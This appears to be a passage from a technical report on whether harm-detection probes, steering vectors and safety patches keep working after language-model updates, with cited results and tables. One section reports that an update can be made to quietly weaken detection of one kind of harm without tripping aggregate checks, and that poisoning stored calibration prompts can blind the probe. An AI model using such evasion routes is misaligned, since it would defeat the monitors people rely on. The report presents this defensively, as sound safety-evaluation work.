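Estimating a 1% alarm rate to within 50% of its value in either direction takes 1,600 harmless prompts, and estimating it to within 25% takes 6,400. For a 0.1% rate, estimating to within 25% takes 64,000. A developer with real traffic can usually collect this many, provided someone has checked that the prompts are harmless.

Berlin, of Cisco AI Defense, goes further and recalibrates the entire range of scores at every release. A calibrated score of 0.5 always corresponds to a 0.1% false-positive rate, so systems that rely on the classifier can keep their thresholds. In a test on credit-card fraud, false-positive rates on new data were within about 2% of their targets, which ranged from 10% down to 0.1%. The method should work for a probe too, but Berlin did not test it on language models.

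The harmless prompts must come from the same kind of traffic as before. According to Shire and Kim, *The base case* found that prompts from a different population left the alarm rate off target. The operator must also keep the stored prompts secure, because tampering with even 1% of them can make the probe miss nearly all harmful requests at the new threshold.

### Why the test also needs harmful prompts

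Testing a probe only on harmless prompts does not show how many harmful prompts it misses. Suppose an update leaves the harmless scores in the first example unchanged but lowers the average harmful score from 3 to 2. The false-positive rate stays at exactly 1%, so every check that uses only harmless prompts would pass, but the true-positive rate falls from 75% to 37%.

An operator could detect this failure from AUROC, which falls from 0.983 to 0.921. But if the drop affected only one kind of harm, making up a tenth of the harmful prompts, overall AUROC would fall by only 0.006, and the operator would have to measure the true-positive rate for that kind of harm separately to notice it. Shire and Kim found that someone who controls an update can deliberately reduce detection of one kind of harm without triggering the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check, although a test on labelled harmful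 prompts did reveal the loss.

A new threshold doesn't guarantee the old level of detection either. After the Mistral update that raised false alarms to 15%, the frozen probe caught 79.1% of harmful prompts, up from 39.6%. Once Shire and Kim set a new threshold to bring the false-positive rate back to 1%, it caught only 35.1%. On the second dataset, detection with a new threshold fell to 62.6%, from 71.3% before the update. In the other Phase 1 cases, detection stayed close to its old level or rose.

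The choice of harmful prompts affects the result as much as the choice of harmless ones. On the base models, Tsatsos set the probes' thresholds to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts. At those thresholds, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. A detection rate therefore applies only to a particular probe, threshold and set of prompts, and the operator has to use the same harmful prompts on the source model and its successor to compare them.

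This needn't require new labels, because the operator can reuse harmful prompts held back when developing the probe. A hundred would be enough to notice a fall from 74% to 37%, as in the Mistral case that failed open. Detecting a loss of a few percentage points would take many more, and the operator would need enough prompts for each kind of harm that matters.

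## Whether a steering vector keeps its effect, and at what strength

A frozen probe that fails raises the wrong alarms, but a steering vector changes how the model behaves. After an update, the same vector at the same strength may have too little effect to be useful, or enough to damage the model's answers. A developer who carries a vector to a new model version therefore has to check the strength as well as the vector.

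### Strength as a dose

A *dose-response curve* shows how an effect changes with the dose, which here is the steering strength. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reports one for a vector that controls how often a reasoning model stops to check its own work. The vector is computed as in an earlier method, SEAL, by taking the mean activation at points where the model starts to reflect and subtracting the mean at points where it carries on. A negative strength therefore makes the model reflect less. The table gives the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 500 maths problems, with answers cut off after 1,024 tokens.

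| Strength | +70 | +50 | +20 | 0 | −20 | −50 | −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.8% | 7.0% | 12.6% | 18.2% | 25.8% | 34.8% | 42.6% |

Accuracy rises more slowly as the dose grows. Going from 0 to −20 adds 7.6 points, while the larger step from −50 to −100 adds only 7.8. But accuracy was still rising at the strongest dose, so these data don't show where the vector starts to do harm. The short cut-off probably exaggerates the benefit, since a model that reflects less is more likely to finish in time.

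The same strength usually has a weaker effect on a successor with longer activations, because models such as Llama and Qwen rescale each activation to a standard size before a layer processes it. A vector of length 5 is 10% of an activation of length 50 but only 5% of one of length 100. If an update doubled the length of the activations in the example above, a strength of −100 would act like −50, and the gain over the unsteered model would fall from 24.4 points to 16.6, even if the vector still pointed in exactly the right direction. Doubling the strength would restore the gain, similar to how E5 allows for a different dose abroad.

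Relative length is not the only possible yardstick. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, steered models away from harmful tool calls, such as filtering job applicants by neighbourhood, and set the strength by the spread of the activations:

h′ = h + aσd

Here d is a steering vector of length 1, σ is a robust version of the standard deviation of the model's activations along a reference direction, and a is the strength. If a successor's activations are twice as long but vary by the same amount along the vector, the same steering is half as strong relative to their length but just as strong relative to their spread.

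Neither yardstick is enough to choose a strength without a test. Bonás and colleagues measured strength in units of spread and still ended up with −0.25 for Ministral-3-8B and −1 for the larger Ministral-3-14B. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, used vectors to make GPT-2 models less toxic, and chose a strength of 20 for the three smaller sizes but 4 for the largest.

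*PRISM* describes a good procedure for choosing a steering strength. The researchers tried six strengths from 0.25 to 8 in each direction on validation scenarios. They ruled out any that lowered accuracy on legitimate tool tasks, or raised the rate of malformed, truncated or garbled output, by more than 5 points. From the rest, they chose the smallest strength whose benefit was within one standard error of the best.

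### Two ratios, and what each can hide

A vector's effect is the model's score with the vector minus its score without it. Two ratios describe how well the effect carries over:

source ratio = effect of the carried vector on the successor ÷ its effect on the source model

re-derivation ratio = effect of the carried vector on the successor ÷ effect of a re-derived vector on the successor

Both can be calculated from an experiment by Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors for mathematical reasoning, one for each layer, while keeping the model's weights fixed. They then swapped the vectors between related versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The table shows the results for vectors trained on the base models, as average percentage scores over six maths benchmarks.

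| Successor | Unsteered | Carried vectors | Re-derived vectors | Source ratio | Re-derivation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 13.4 | 23.2 | 23.8 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 11.3 | 19.5 | 34.1 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8 | 37.5 | 38.9 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3 | 23.4 | 42.8 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, base model's prompt format | 3.3 | 17.0 | 21.8 | 1.66 | 0.74 |
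| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another prompt format | 11.8 | 11.7 | 26.1 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

Someone has to measure the successor without steering to know how much the vectors contribute. The same vectors added 24.4 points to the base model's score but only 1.7 to the 7B instruct model's, which was already 35.8 without them. The steered scores alone, 36.4 for the base model and 37.5 for the instruct model, would have suggested that the vectors kept their full effect.

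The source ratio of 0.07 makes the loss of effect look larger than it is, because even re-derived vectors add only 3.1 points to this model. A high source ratio can hide a shortfall. On Llama, in the base model's prompt format, the carried vectors had a larger effect than on the source model, but re-derived vectors still scored almost 5 points higher than the carried ones.

The re-derivation ratio has the opposite weakness, because it can be high even when steering in general has become less useful. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the carried vectors did almost as well as new ones, but their effect had fallen from 22.2 points to 9.8. The ratio is also erratic when the re-derived effect is small. The worst ratio in the study, −0.34, was for vectors carried from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the actual loss was only about one point.

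Noise in any of the scores also affects the ratios that use them. The 7B base model's unsteered score has a reported uncertainty of almost 6 points, so any source ratio based on it is rough. It is safer to set a margin in points for the carried vector's effect, and to use the ratios afterwards to work out what went wrong.

The two Llama rows differ only in how the prompt was formatted. The carried vectors added 13.7 points in the base model's format and nothing in the other, where re-derived vectors added 14.3. This may be partly because such vectors act on the opening of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, with no steering, gave about three quarters of the vector's gain. A vector that works this way could easily stop working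 when the text just before the answer changes.

A random vector of the same length as the steering vector is a useful control, because an unsteered run can't rule out that any vector of that length would have had the same effect. In *PRISM*, random vectors changed the rate of unsafe tool calls in the larger models by at most 1.63 points, far less than the change from the steering vectors that reduced it.

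### Reusing a vector on related models

Zhuang and colleagues also built a better version of the SEAL vector. SEAL looks for reflection by searching for words such as "wait". The researchers restarted the model ten times from each of 541 points found this way, and only 36 points led to reflection again in at least eight of the ten attempts. They built a new vector from those 36 points and removed the part that seemed to encode the subject of the question. Then they reused both vectors, without rebuilding them, on two other 1.5-billion-parameter models with the same architecture, this time allowing answers of up to 4,096 tokens.

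| Model | Unsteered | SEAL vector | Filtered vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (source) | 60.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 81.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 72.6% | 75.2% | 81.2% |

On DeepScaleR, the source ratio was 0.49 for the filtered vector and 0.21 for the SEAL vector. Tests on the source model alone could not have revealed this difference, because the SEAL vector did well there, raising accuracy by 12.6 points. One plausible reason for its lower ratio is that a vector built from noisy examples contains more that is specific to the source model.

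The falling ratios partly reflect how much room each model had to improve. The filtered vector removed 45% of the errors on the source model, 46% on Nemotron and 31% on DeepScaleR, so by this measure it worked as well on Nemotron as on the source model. Because the experiment did not include re-derived vectors, it can't show whether the shortfall on DeepScaleR came from the vector's direction, the steering strength, or the model benefiting less from reduced reflection.

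A steering vector can also fail in a new model because the activation coordinates have changed order or sign. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, points out that in many current models, reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs leaves every output unchanged if the weights are adjusted to match. Coordinate 17 in the old model might then correspond to minus coordinate 203 in the new one. The old vector would push in the wrong direction unless someone reordered its coordinates and flipped their signs in the same way.

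Further training seems to leave most coordinates where they were. Sweeney moved a sentiment vector between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its maths version, either unchanged or after matching the two models' coordinates. The table gives the steering effect as the shift in log-probability towards positive text.

| Transfer | Unchanged | Reordered | Reordered, signs matched | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to Math | 1.18 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
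| Math to Base | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Reordering slightly weakened the vector both times, and rotation helped in one direction but hurt in the other. So when a new model version is trained further from the same weights, it makes sense to start with the unchanged vector.

Matching is harder when the coordinates have actually moved. Sweeney scrambled the coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B differently at the start of each of nine fine-tuning runs, then tried to match coordinates between the runs after 1,500 steps. Comparing the final checkpoints directly recovered 60.3% of the coordinates on average, while chaining matches between checkpoints saved every two steps recovered 91.1%. These percentages don't measure how much of a steering effect survives. Chaining did slightly worse than direct matching on Llama-3.2-1B, where one bad match could corrupt all the later ones. Using a saved record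 of the original scrambling recovered every coordinate in both models, so a developer who deliberately transforms a model's weights should save the transformation.

An old steering vector is unlikely to work on a separately pretrained successor without a linear map fitted between the two models' activations. Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B have the same width, but only 15 of their 1,536 coordinates had a partner in the other model that stayed the same across four sets of prompts. Using one model's activations unchanged to predict the other's was worse than guessing the average, while a fitted linear map explained 47% of the variance.

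### Mapping a vector to a model of a different width

When the old and new models have different widths, the developer has to map the vector or re-derive it. A linear map uses a fitted matrix A and offset p to predict the new activations from the old, which is the reverse of the direction Duan uses to realign probes.

h_new ≈ A h_old + p

A steering vector is a difference between two averages, so the offset cancels and the new vector is Av. In the earlier toy model, the averages for refused and answered requests were (3, 2) and (1, 1). Suppose the successor has three coordinates, and A turns (x, y) into (x, 2y, x + y). The averages become (3, 4, 5) and (1, 2, 2), plus the same offset, and their difference is (2, 2, 3). Applying A directly to the old vector, (2, 1), gives the same result. The vector's length has grown from 2.2 to 4.1, so the developer has to find a new strength.

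Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, fitted a map from Gemma-2-2B (width 2,304) to Gemma-2-9B (width 3,584). On most of the multiple-choice tasks they tested, mapped vectors gave results close to those of vectors built on the larger model, over a range of strengths. However, their formula adds the offset p to each vector, so all mapped vectors share a component unrelated to the behaviour. They also note that another group, working at the same time, found mixed or negative results for similar maps.

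Lee and colleagues fitted their map between models without running any prompts. They used the output vectors of 100,000 tokens, which a model compares with its final activation to choose the next token. When they carried steering vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version, the effect mostly changed with strength in much the same way as it did with the 8B version's own vectors. The behaviours tested included sycophancy and hallucination. The output vectors of different Gemma 2 models were much less alike, so this method may not work for every model family.

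*PRISM* gives the most direct evidence on safety. Bonás and colleagues fitted maps on 1,024 harmless prompts and transferred steering vectors from smaller models to larger ones in the same family. They chose the steering strength for each model using the procedure described above.

| Model | Vector | Strength | Responses with unsafe tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | Own | −0.25 | 20.6% → 14.6% |
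| Ministral-3-14B | Mapped from 8B | −1 | 18.6% → 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Own | −4 | 69.5% → 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Mapped from 8B | −4 | 48.4% → 13.0% |

The mapped vectors reduced unsafe calls more than the original vectors did on the smaller models, with source ratios of about 1.3. Accuracy on legitimate tool tasks fell by 0.8 points on Ministral-3-14B and did not change on Llama-3.1-70B. The two Qwen models could not be tested this way because none of their 340 unsteered validation responses contained a relevant call.

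The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. On Llama-3.1-70B, the estimated reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on which AI model judged the responses, and no human checked the labels. The 800 responses per condition came from only 40 scenarios, many of them closely related. The larger models are also other sizes in the same family, not later versions.

A map doesn't save much testing either, since the developer still needs the successor's activations and has to tune the strength on its behaviour. It can help when examples of bad behaviour are scarce, because a well-aligned successor may produce too few unsafe calls to build a vector from, while an older or weaker model produces plenty. If the old labelled examples work just as well on the new model, re-deriving the vector is simpler. *PRISM* found that mapped vectors were not consistently better than ones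 built on the larger model.

### When some prompts move the wrong way

Suppose a vector raises the chance of refusal by 10 percentage points on each of 100 harmful prompts. On the successor, it raises the chance by 20 points on 80 of them and lowers it by 30 on the other 20. The average effect is still 10 points and the source ratio is 1, even though the vector now makes refusal less likely on 20 harmful prompts.

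Adding the same steering vector can make a model more likely to refuse some prompts and less likely to refuse others, because their activations start at different positions along the vector. For example, a model might refuse most readily when an activation's position is about 5, and less readily on either side. Adding 3 would then increase refusal for a prompt at 2, by moving it to 5, but reduce refusal for a prompt already at 5, by moving it to 8.

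Average scores can hide differences between benchmarks. The vectors that lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score by one point lowered its score on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, by 4.0 points and raised its score on OlympiadBench by 0.9. Differences between languages can be larger. In *PRISM*, vectors built from a single language reduced unsafe calls on Llama-3.1-8B by 44 points in that language and by 20 points in the others. On Hindi prompts, vectors from other languages reduced unsafe calls by only 5 points, compared with 40 for the Hindi vector. A new model version tested only in English could therefore pass even if the vector did almost nothing for some of its users. *PRISM* tested legitimate tool use only in English, so the side effects in other languages are unknown.

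A high correlation between steered scores doesn't show that two vectors affect individual prompts in the same way. Bello and colleagues found high correlations between individual questions' scores under mapped and re-derived vectors, but both sets of scores came from the same model, which strongly favours some answers even without steering. Two vectors that did nothing would give perfectly correlated scores. Subtracting each question's unsteered score before correlating would show whether the two vectors move the same questions in the same direction.

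The more direct check is to run every prompt on the successor with and without the vector and count those whose answers get worse. Some will get worse by chance if the model samples its answers. In Zhuang and colleagues' tests, the model did not reflect in any of ten new attempts at 54% of the points where they had found a reflection keyword. A developer should therefore generate several answers per prompt and compare two unsteered runs first. If 4% of prompts switch from refusal to compliance between unsteered runs and 9% do so under steering, the vector is probably responsible for most of the difference. The developer should repeat the count after any change in strength, because a higher strength that restores a weak average effect may make the answers to these prompts even worse.

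## Whether a safety patch in the weights survives later training

An operator can switch off a steering vector or change its strength while the model runs. A patch written into the weights is harder to track because later training changes the same weights. Arif and colleagues avoid this problem by placing their patch in front of the input. After an update, an edit to the weights may still be there without having its old effect, so a developer has to check separately whether the edit remains and whether it still works.

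### An edit can stay in place and stop working

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues wrote steering directions into the weights of five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then trained all the weights further. One edit made the models' answers shorter. The researchers found a direction d, of length 1, that separates prompts asking for a brief answer from prompts that don't, and changed the matrices W whose output the model adds to its activations:

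W′ = W + a·d(dᵀW)

The edit, with strength a, multiplies the component of W's output along d by 1 + a and leaves the rest unchanged. If d is the first of two coordinates and a is 0.5, an output of (2, 3) becomes (3, 3). This edit can only amplify a signal that is already there, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount to every activation.

A second edit made the models refuse fewer harmful requests. After each edit, the researchers applied either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and calculated how much of the effect remained:

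preservation = (original − after training) / (original − after edit)

A value of 1 means the full effect remains, and 0 means the model has returned to its original behaviour. The table shows the results for brevity, measured as the average number of tokens in answers to 300 prompts that asked for a very brief summary.

| Model | Original | Edited | After fine-tuning | Preservation, fine-tuning | After RLHF | Preservation, RLHF |
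|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 | 54.6 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 | 77.4 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 | 75.1 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 | 15.3 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 | 74.5 | 0.96 |

After supervised fine-tuning, three of the five models kept the whole effect and two lost most or all of it, giving a mean preservation of 0.73. After RLHF the mean was 1.03. The refusal edit did worse under supervised fine-tuning, with a mean of 0.31 and a range from −0.04 to 0.56. After RLHF its mean was 0.98.

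The edit itself hardly changed in any of these runs. To measure this, the researchers compared the edit, E, with the change that later training made to the same matrices, U:

share reversed = −(U · E) / (E · E)

Suppose an edit changes two weights by (4, 0) and later training changes them by (−0.02, 3). Training has moved the weights three quarters as far as the edit did, but it has reversed only 0.02 of the edit's 4, or 0.5%. Across the 20 real runs, training reversed 0.09% of the edit on average and at most 0.79%. The maximum came from a SOLAR-10.7B run in which refusals had returned to their original level.

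Some other part of the model must therefore have compensated, but the researchers did not trace which part and measured only the matrices that contained the edit. Experiments on factual edits, which change a model's answer to a particular question, also suggest that changes elsewhere in the model can undo an edit. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* that training only the unedited layers, which leaves the edited weights unchanged, erased the effects of more edits than training all the layers did.

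So a developer can't confirm that a patch still works by finding it in the weights.

### What the training data can and can't explain

Glass and colleagues think an edit loses more of its effect when the training data oppose it. They estimate that about 0.1% of their fine-tuning examples (about 260 of 262,144) were refusals, while few examples directly rewarded long answers. Their explanation fits the averages, but they did not vary the share of opposing examples, and two models lost their brevity anyway.

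Cheng and colleagues found that unrelated training can also damage factual edits. They fine-tuned edited models on commonsense questions and counted how many edits still worked. After 100 edits by one method, full fine-tuning lowered the edit success rate from 99% to 98% on GPT-J and from 86% to 23% on Llama 2. LoRA did more damage than full fine-tuning on GPT-J but less on Llama 2.

For the same reason, the steering results don't show that RLHF itself disrupts edits less than supervised fine-tuning does. Supervised fine-tuning used a different dataset, a learning rate ten times as high, and 1,024 steps compared with about 420 for RLHF. It also changed the weights two to three times as much along the edited direction. RLHF may have preserved the edits simply because it involved less training.

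### What the unedited models add

The preservation formula compares the trained model with the original one, so it counts any effect of training as an effect of the edit. To separate the two effects, Glass and colleagues also trained the unedited models. RLHF alone shortened their answers from 107.8 to 95.9 tokens on average, while the edited models averaged 59.4 after training. The edit was clearly still working, but RLHF caused some of the shortening.

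One can correct for this by replacing "original − after training" in the formula with the difference between the unedited and edited models after the same training. Mean preservation under RLHF then falls from 1.03 to 0.86. For Llama-3.1-8B it falls from 1.09 to 0.64, because RLHF shortened the unedited model's answers by 38 tokens.

The correction can also show that more of an edit survived. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised SOLAR's refusal rate from 60% to 79%, while the edited version ended at 62% after fine-tuning. The original formula gives −0.04, which implies that nothing remained of the edit, but the 17-point difference between the two fine-tuned models is about 30% of the edit's initial effect.

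The researchers ran this control for refusal only after supervised fine-tuning, and for brevity only after RLHF. It is therefore unclear whether supervised fine-tuning strengthened the brevity edit in two Llama models or would have shortened their answers even without the edit.

A model's safety score before later training doesn't predict how much of its safety will remain afterwards. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) compared several ways of passing safe behaviour from a teacher model to a student. Attacks on two of the students initially succeeded only 1.78% and 0.31% of the time, but after fine-tuning they succeeded 15.82% and 15.47% of the time. A third student that started out about as safe lost less of its safety. A developer who expects customers to fine-tune a patched model should therefore fine-tune a copy first and test its safety.

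### Moving a patch to a separately trained release

Instead of training a patched model further, a developer may want to lift the patch out and add it to a new release. The usual way is with a *task vector*, which is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

The developer then adds τ, sometimes multiplied by a scaling factor, to the weights of the new base model. Like a steering vector, τ can fail to transfer even between models with the same architecture if their internal units are ordered differently.

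In a hypothetical layer with two units, the first responds to threats and the second to politeness. A patch of (2, 0) strengthens the link from threats to refusal. If the new model has the same two units in the opposite order, the same patch makes it refuse polite requests. Reordering the patch to (0, 2) restores the intended effect.

Researchers call this kind of matching *re-basin* because it aims to bring both models into the same low-error region, or basin, of the space of possible weights. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The method first pairs whole attention heads, using a measure that doesn't depend on the order of the units inside them. It then matches the units within each pair, so units from different heads never mix. Matching needs only the two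 models' weights, without data or training.

They tested it on two releases of an image model with the same design but different pretraining data. The table gives the new release's accuracy on four tasks they had fine-tuned the old release to do.

| Task | New release alone | Task vector added unchanged | Task vector reordered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 49.0% | 41.4% | 54.0% |
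| Textures | 47.5% | 47.4% | 47.7% |
| Traffic signs | 43.4% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| House numbers | 46.0% | 24.0% | 49.6% |

Adding the house-number vector unchanged also lowered the score on an unrelated image test by 16.5 points, compared with 0.5 points after reordering. Reordering therefore prevented most of the harm, but it transferred little of the skill, given that the fine-tuned old model scored above 95% on every task except textures. When the researchers used ten labelled images per class to tune the reordered vector's strength for each layer, its gain on house numbers rose from 3.6 to 10.5 points. Tuning the unchanged vector in the same way still left a loss of 16 points.

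Reordering also requires models of the same width. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (Son, Jung and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit by fitting two rotations per layer, one for the activations that enter the layer and one for the training gradients at its output. Its results came closer to direct fine-tuning than those of earlier methods. Neither group tested safety patches.

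Matching may be unnecessary when two versions are closely related. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) added the difference between the instruct and base versions of Llama 3.0 8B, unchanged, to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy on grade-school maths rose from 56.6% to 79.8%, close to the official Llama 3.1 instruct model's 86.5%. On harder maths it reached only 29.9%, compared with 50.3% for the official model. They did not measure refusals.

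A patch can also fail to transfer between checkpoints from the same training run. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned several pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on maths and added each resulting task vector to the final checkpoint. The vector from a checkpoint 6,000 steps earlier raised the final checkpoint's score from 65.5% to 77.1%, slightly above the 75.5% from fine-tuning it directly. A vector from early in pretraining lowered the score to 19.6%.

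*Turning the Spell Around* (2025) reports writing a safety direction from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct into Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has the same width, without matching any units. This improved safety more than the smaller model's own direction did, which is hard to explain if unit order matters this much. A random direction of the same length would be a useful comparison.

### One patch for many fine-tuned models

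A patch may be easier to reuse across models that customers have fine-tuned from the same base. The developer adds the patch after the fine-tuning, so it doesn't have to survive any training, but it must still work on weights that have changed since the developer built it.

In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) built a safety patch to add to a model after fine-tuning. They repeatedly fine-tuned a copy of the base model on a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples. After each step, they froze the copy and trained the patch, a LoRA adapter, to restore refusals without hurting performance on ordinary tasks. They made one patch for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and one for Qwen3.5-9B, then added each at a fixed strength to other fine-tuned versions of the same model.

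Without a patch, the versions trained wholly or partly on harmful data gave safe responses to at most 20% of harmful prompts. With the patch, they gave safe responses to 94% to 100%, and accuracy on the customers' own tasks changed by at most 1.7 points. Some older methods lowered accuracy much more. In one case, SafeDelta reached 98% safety, but the model's maths accuracy fell from 40% to 2%.

Li and colleagues also varied which models they trained the patch on. The last column gives the base model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, with each patch attached.

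| Patch trained on | Safe responses | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 9.6% | 68.3% |
| Base model only | 16.0% | 65.9% |
| Final damaged model only | 9.0% | 66.4% |
| Successive damaged models (TRACE) | 100% | 68.0% |

A patch that had been attached only to the base model was almost useless on that model's descendants, which is a good reason to build and test a patch on several altered versions of a model. However, the TRACE patch learned a single fixed refusal sentence, and the researchers left borderline requests to future work, so the patch might refuse too many harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They also did not carry a patch from one base model to the next.

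Han and Takahashi did measure needless refusals. Their Safety Direction Adapter has the same form as the brevity edit above, but uses a direction that strengthens safe behaviour. They applied it to public models that other people had fine-tuned. The table shows the average change in points for the version they used at every size. A higher number is always better, so a negative number under "Needless refusals" means more of them.

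| Base model | Models patched | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Needless refusals | Knowledge and reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

The patch made every group safer on average, but at 27 billion parameters the losses on ordinary use slightly outweighed the gains. Building the direction another way gave a much worse tradeoff on Qwen3-1.7B, where it improved results on cyber misuse by 26.8 points but worsened them by 21.8 points on needless refusals and 12.8 points on knowledge and reasoning.

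Three of the eight Llama-3.2-1B models got worse overall, by 1.1 to 2.0 points. Two of the three had scored above the original instruct model before patching, so they had less to repair. For one of these, Vikhr-Instruct, Han and Takahashi rebuilt the direction using ordinary instructions as the harmless examples, which turned an average loss of 1.8 points into a gain of 0.5.

Differences this small are uncertain, because all three AI judges gave the same label to only 22.4% of the responses. With a single judge, the measured result for the smaller models could change from an average safety gain to a loss.

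The results of RESTA, an older method that adds a safety task vector, depend heavily on the models tested. In Han and Takahashi's comparison on the Llama-3.2-1B group, it matched their patch's average gain and slightly reduced needless refusals. Li and colleagues tried it on Llama models trained only on harmful data. It restored safety to 99% for one dataset, but reached only 15% and 8% for the other two, where the unpatched models had scored 10% and 11%. The two studies used different strengths and tests, but a developer who has validated a patch only on ordinary fine-tuned models still has little evidence that it will work on one trained to be harmful.

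## Whether internal similarity can replace behavioural tests

Developers have good reason to want an internal check, even though finding a patch intact in the weights doesn't show that it still works. Comparing two models' weights or activations takes few resources, while testing behaviour can take thousands of prompts and a reliable way to score the answers. Similarly, when a medical outcome is slow or expensive to measure, researchers often measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead, such as the blood-pressure readings in some bridging studies. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) defines a surrogate endpoint as a biomarker or intermediate endpoint meant to substitute for a clinical endpoint, which reflects how a patient feels, functions or survives.

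### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart-attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors had reason to hope that drugs that suppress these beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients first tried the drugs, and the 1,727 whose extra beats were under control were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo. The surrogate measure, extra heartbeats, had therefore improved in every patient before the comparison began.

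Of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped testing both drugs. Journal Watch summarises the final analysis, in which 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

Extra heartbeats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them, but a drug can also affect survival in other ways. Suppose suppressing the extra beats lowers the death rate from 3% to 2%, while the drug's other effects add 6 percentage points. The death rate rises to 8%, but a doctor who looks only at the heartbeat recordings sees an improvement.

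### What validates a surrogate

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, the main requirement is roughly

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The surrogate must predict the outcome, and once a patient's surrogate result is known, knowing which treatment the patient took must not improve the prediction. In the example above, extra beats do predict death, but two patients with equally few extra beats have different risks if only one of them takes the drug.

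*Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists four conditions that researchers check in practice:

- The treatment improves the true outcome.
- The treatment improves the surrogate.
- The surrogate and the outcome are correlated.
- The treatment's effect on the outcome is no longer significant after adjusting for the surrogate.

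A non-significant result meets the last condition, and a small trial can produce one by chance. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* notes that single trials have mostly lacked the power to check Prentice's requirement. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the requirement probably unrealistic, because the surrogate must account for the whole effect of the treatment.

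Statisticians now often combine many trials instead. They estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the outcome in each trial, then calculate the *trial-level R²*, the share of the variation in outcome effects across trials that the surrogate effects explain. Weir and Taylor also describe the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would predict a real effect on the outcome.

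In a test of whether an internal measure predicts the effects of model updates, each update would count as one trial. Running ten thousand prompts before and after a single update measures that update's effects precisely, but it provides only one data point for the test.

A surrogate that works in one setting may fail in another. FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* explains that the agency decides case by case whether to accept a surrogate, based partly on the disease, the patients and how the drug works.

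### Why blood concentration is different

Bioequivalence studies also rely on a surrogate, the concentration of a drug in the blood. It is a good surrogate because the molecule and the people who take it stay the same, so there are few other ways for a new tablet to affect the outcome, though an inactive ingredient could still cause an allergic reaction.

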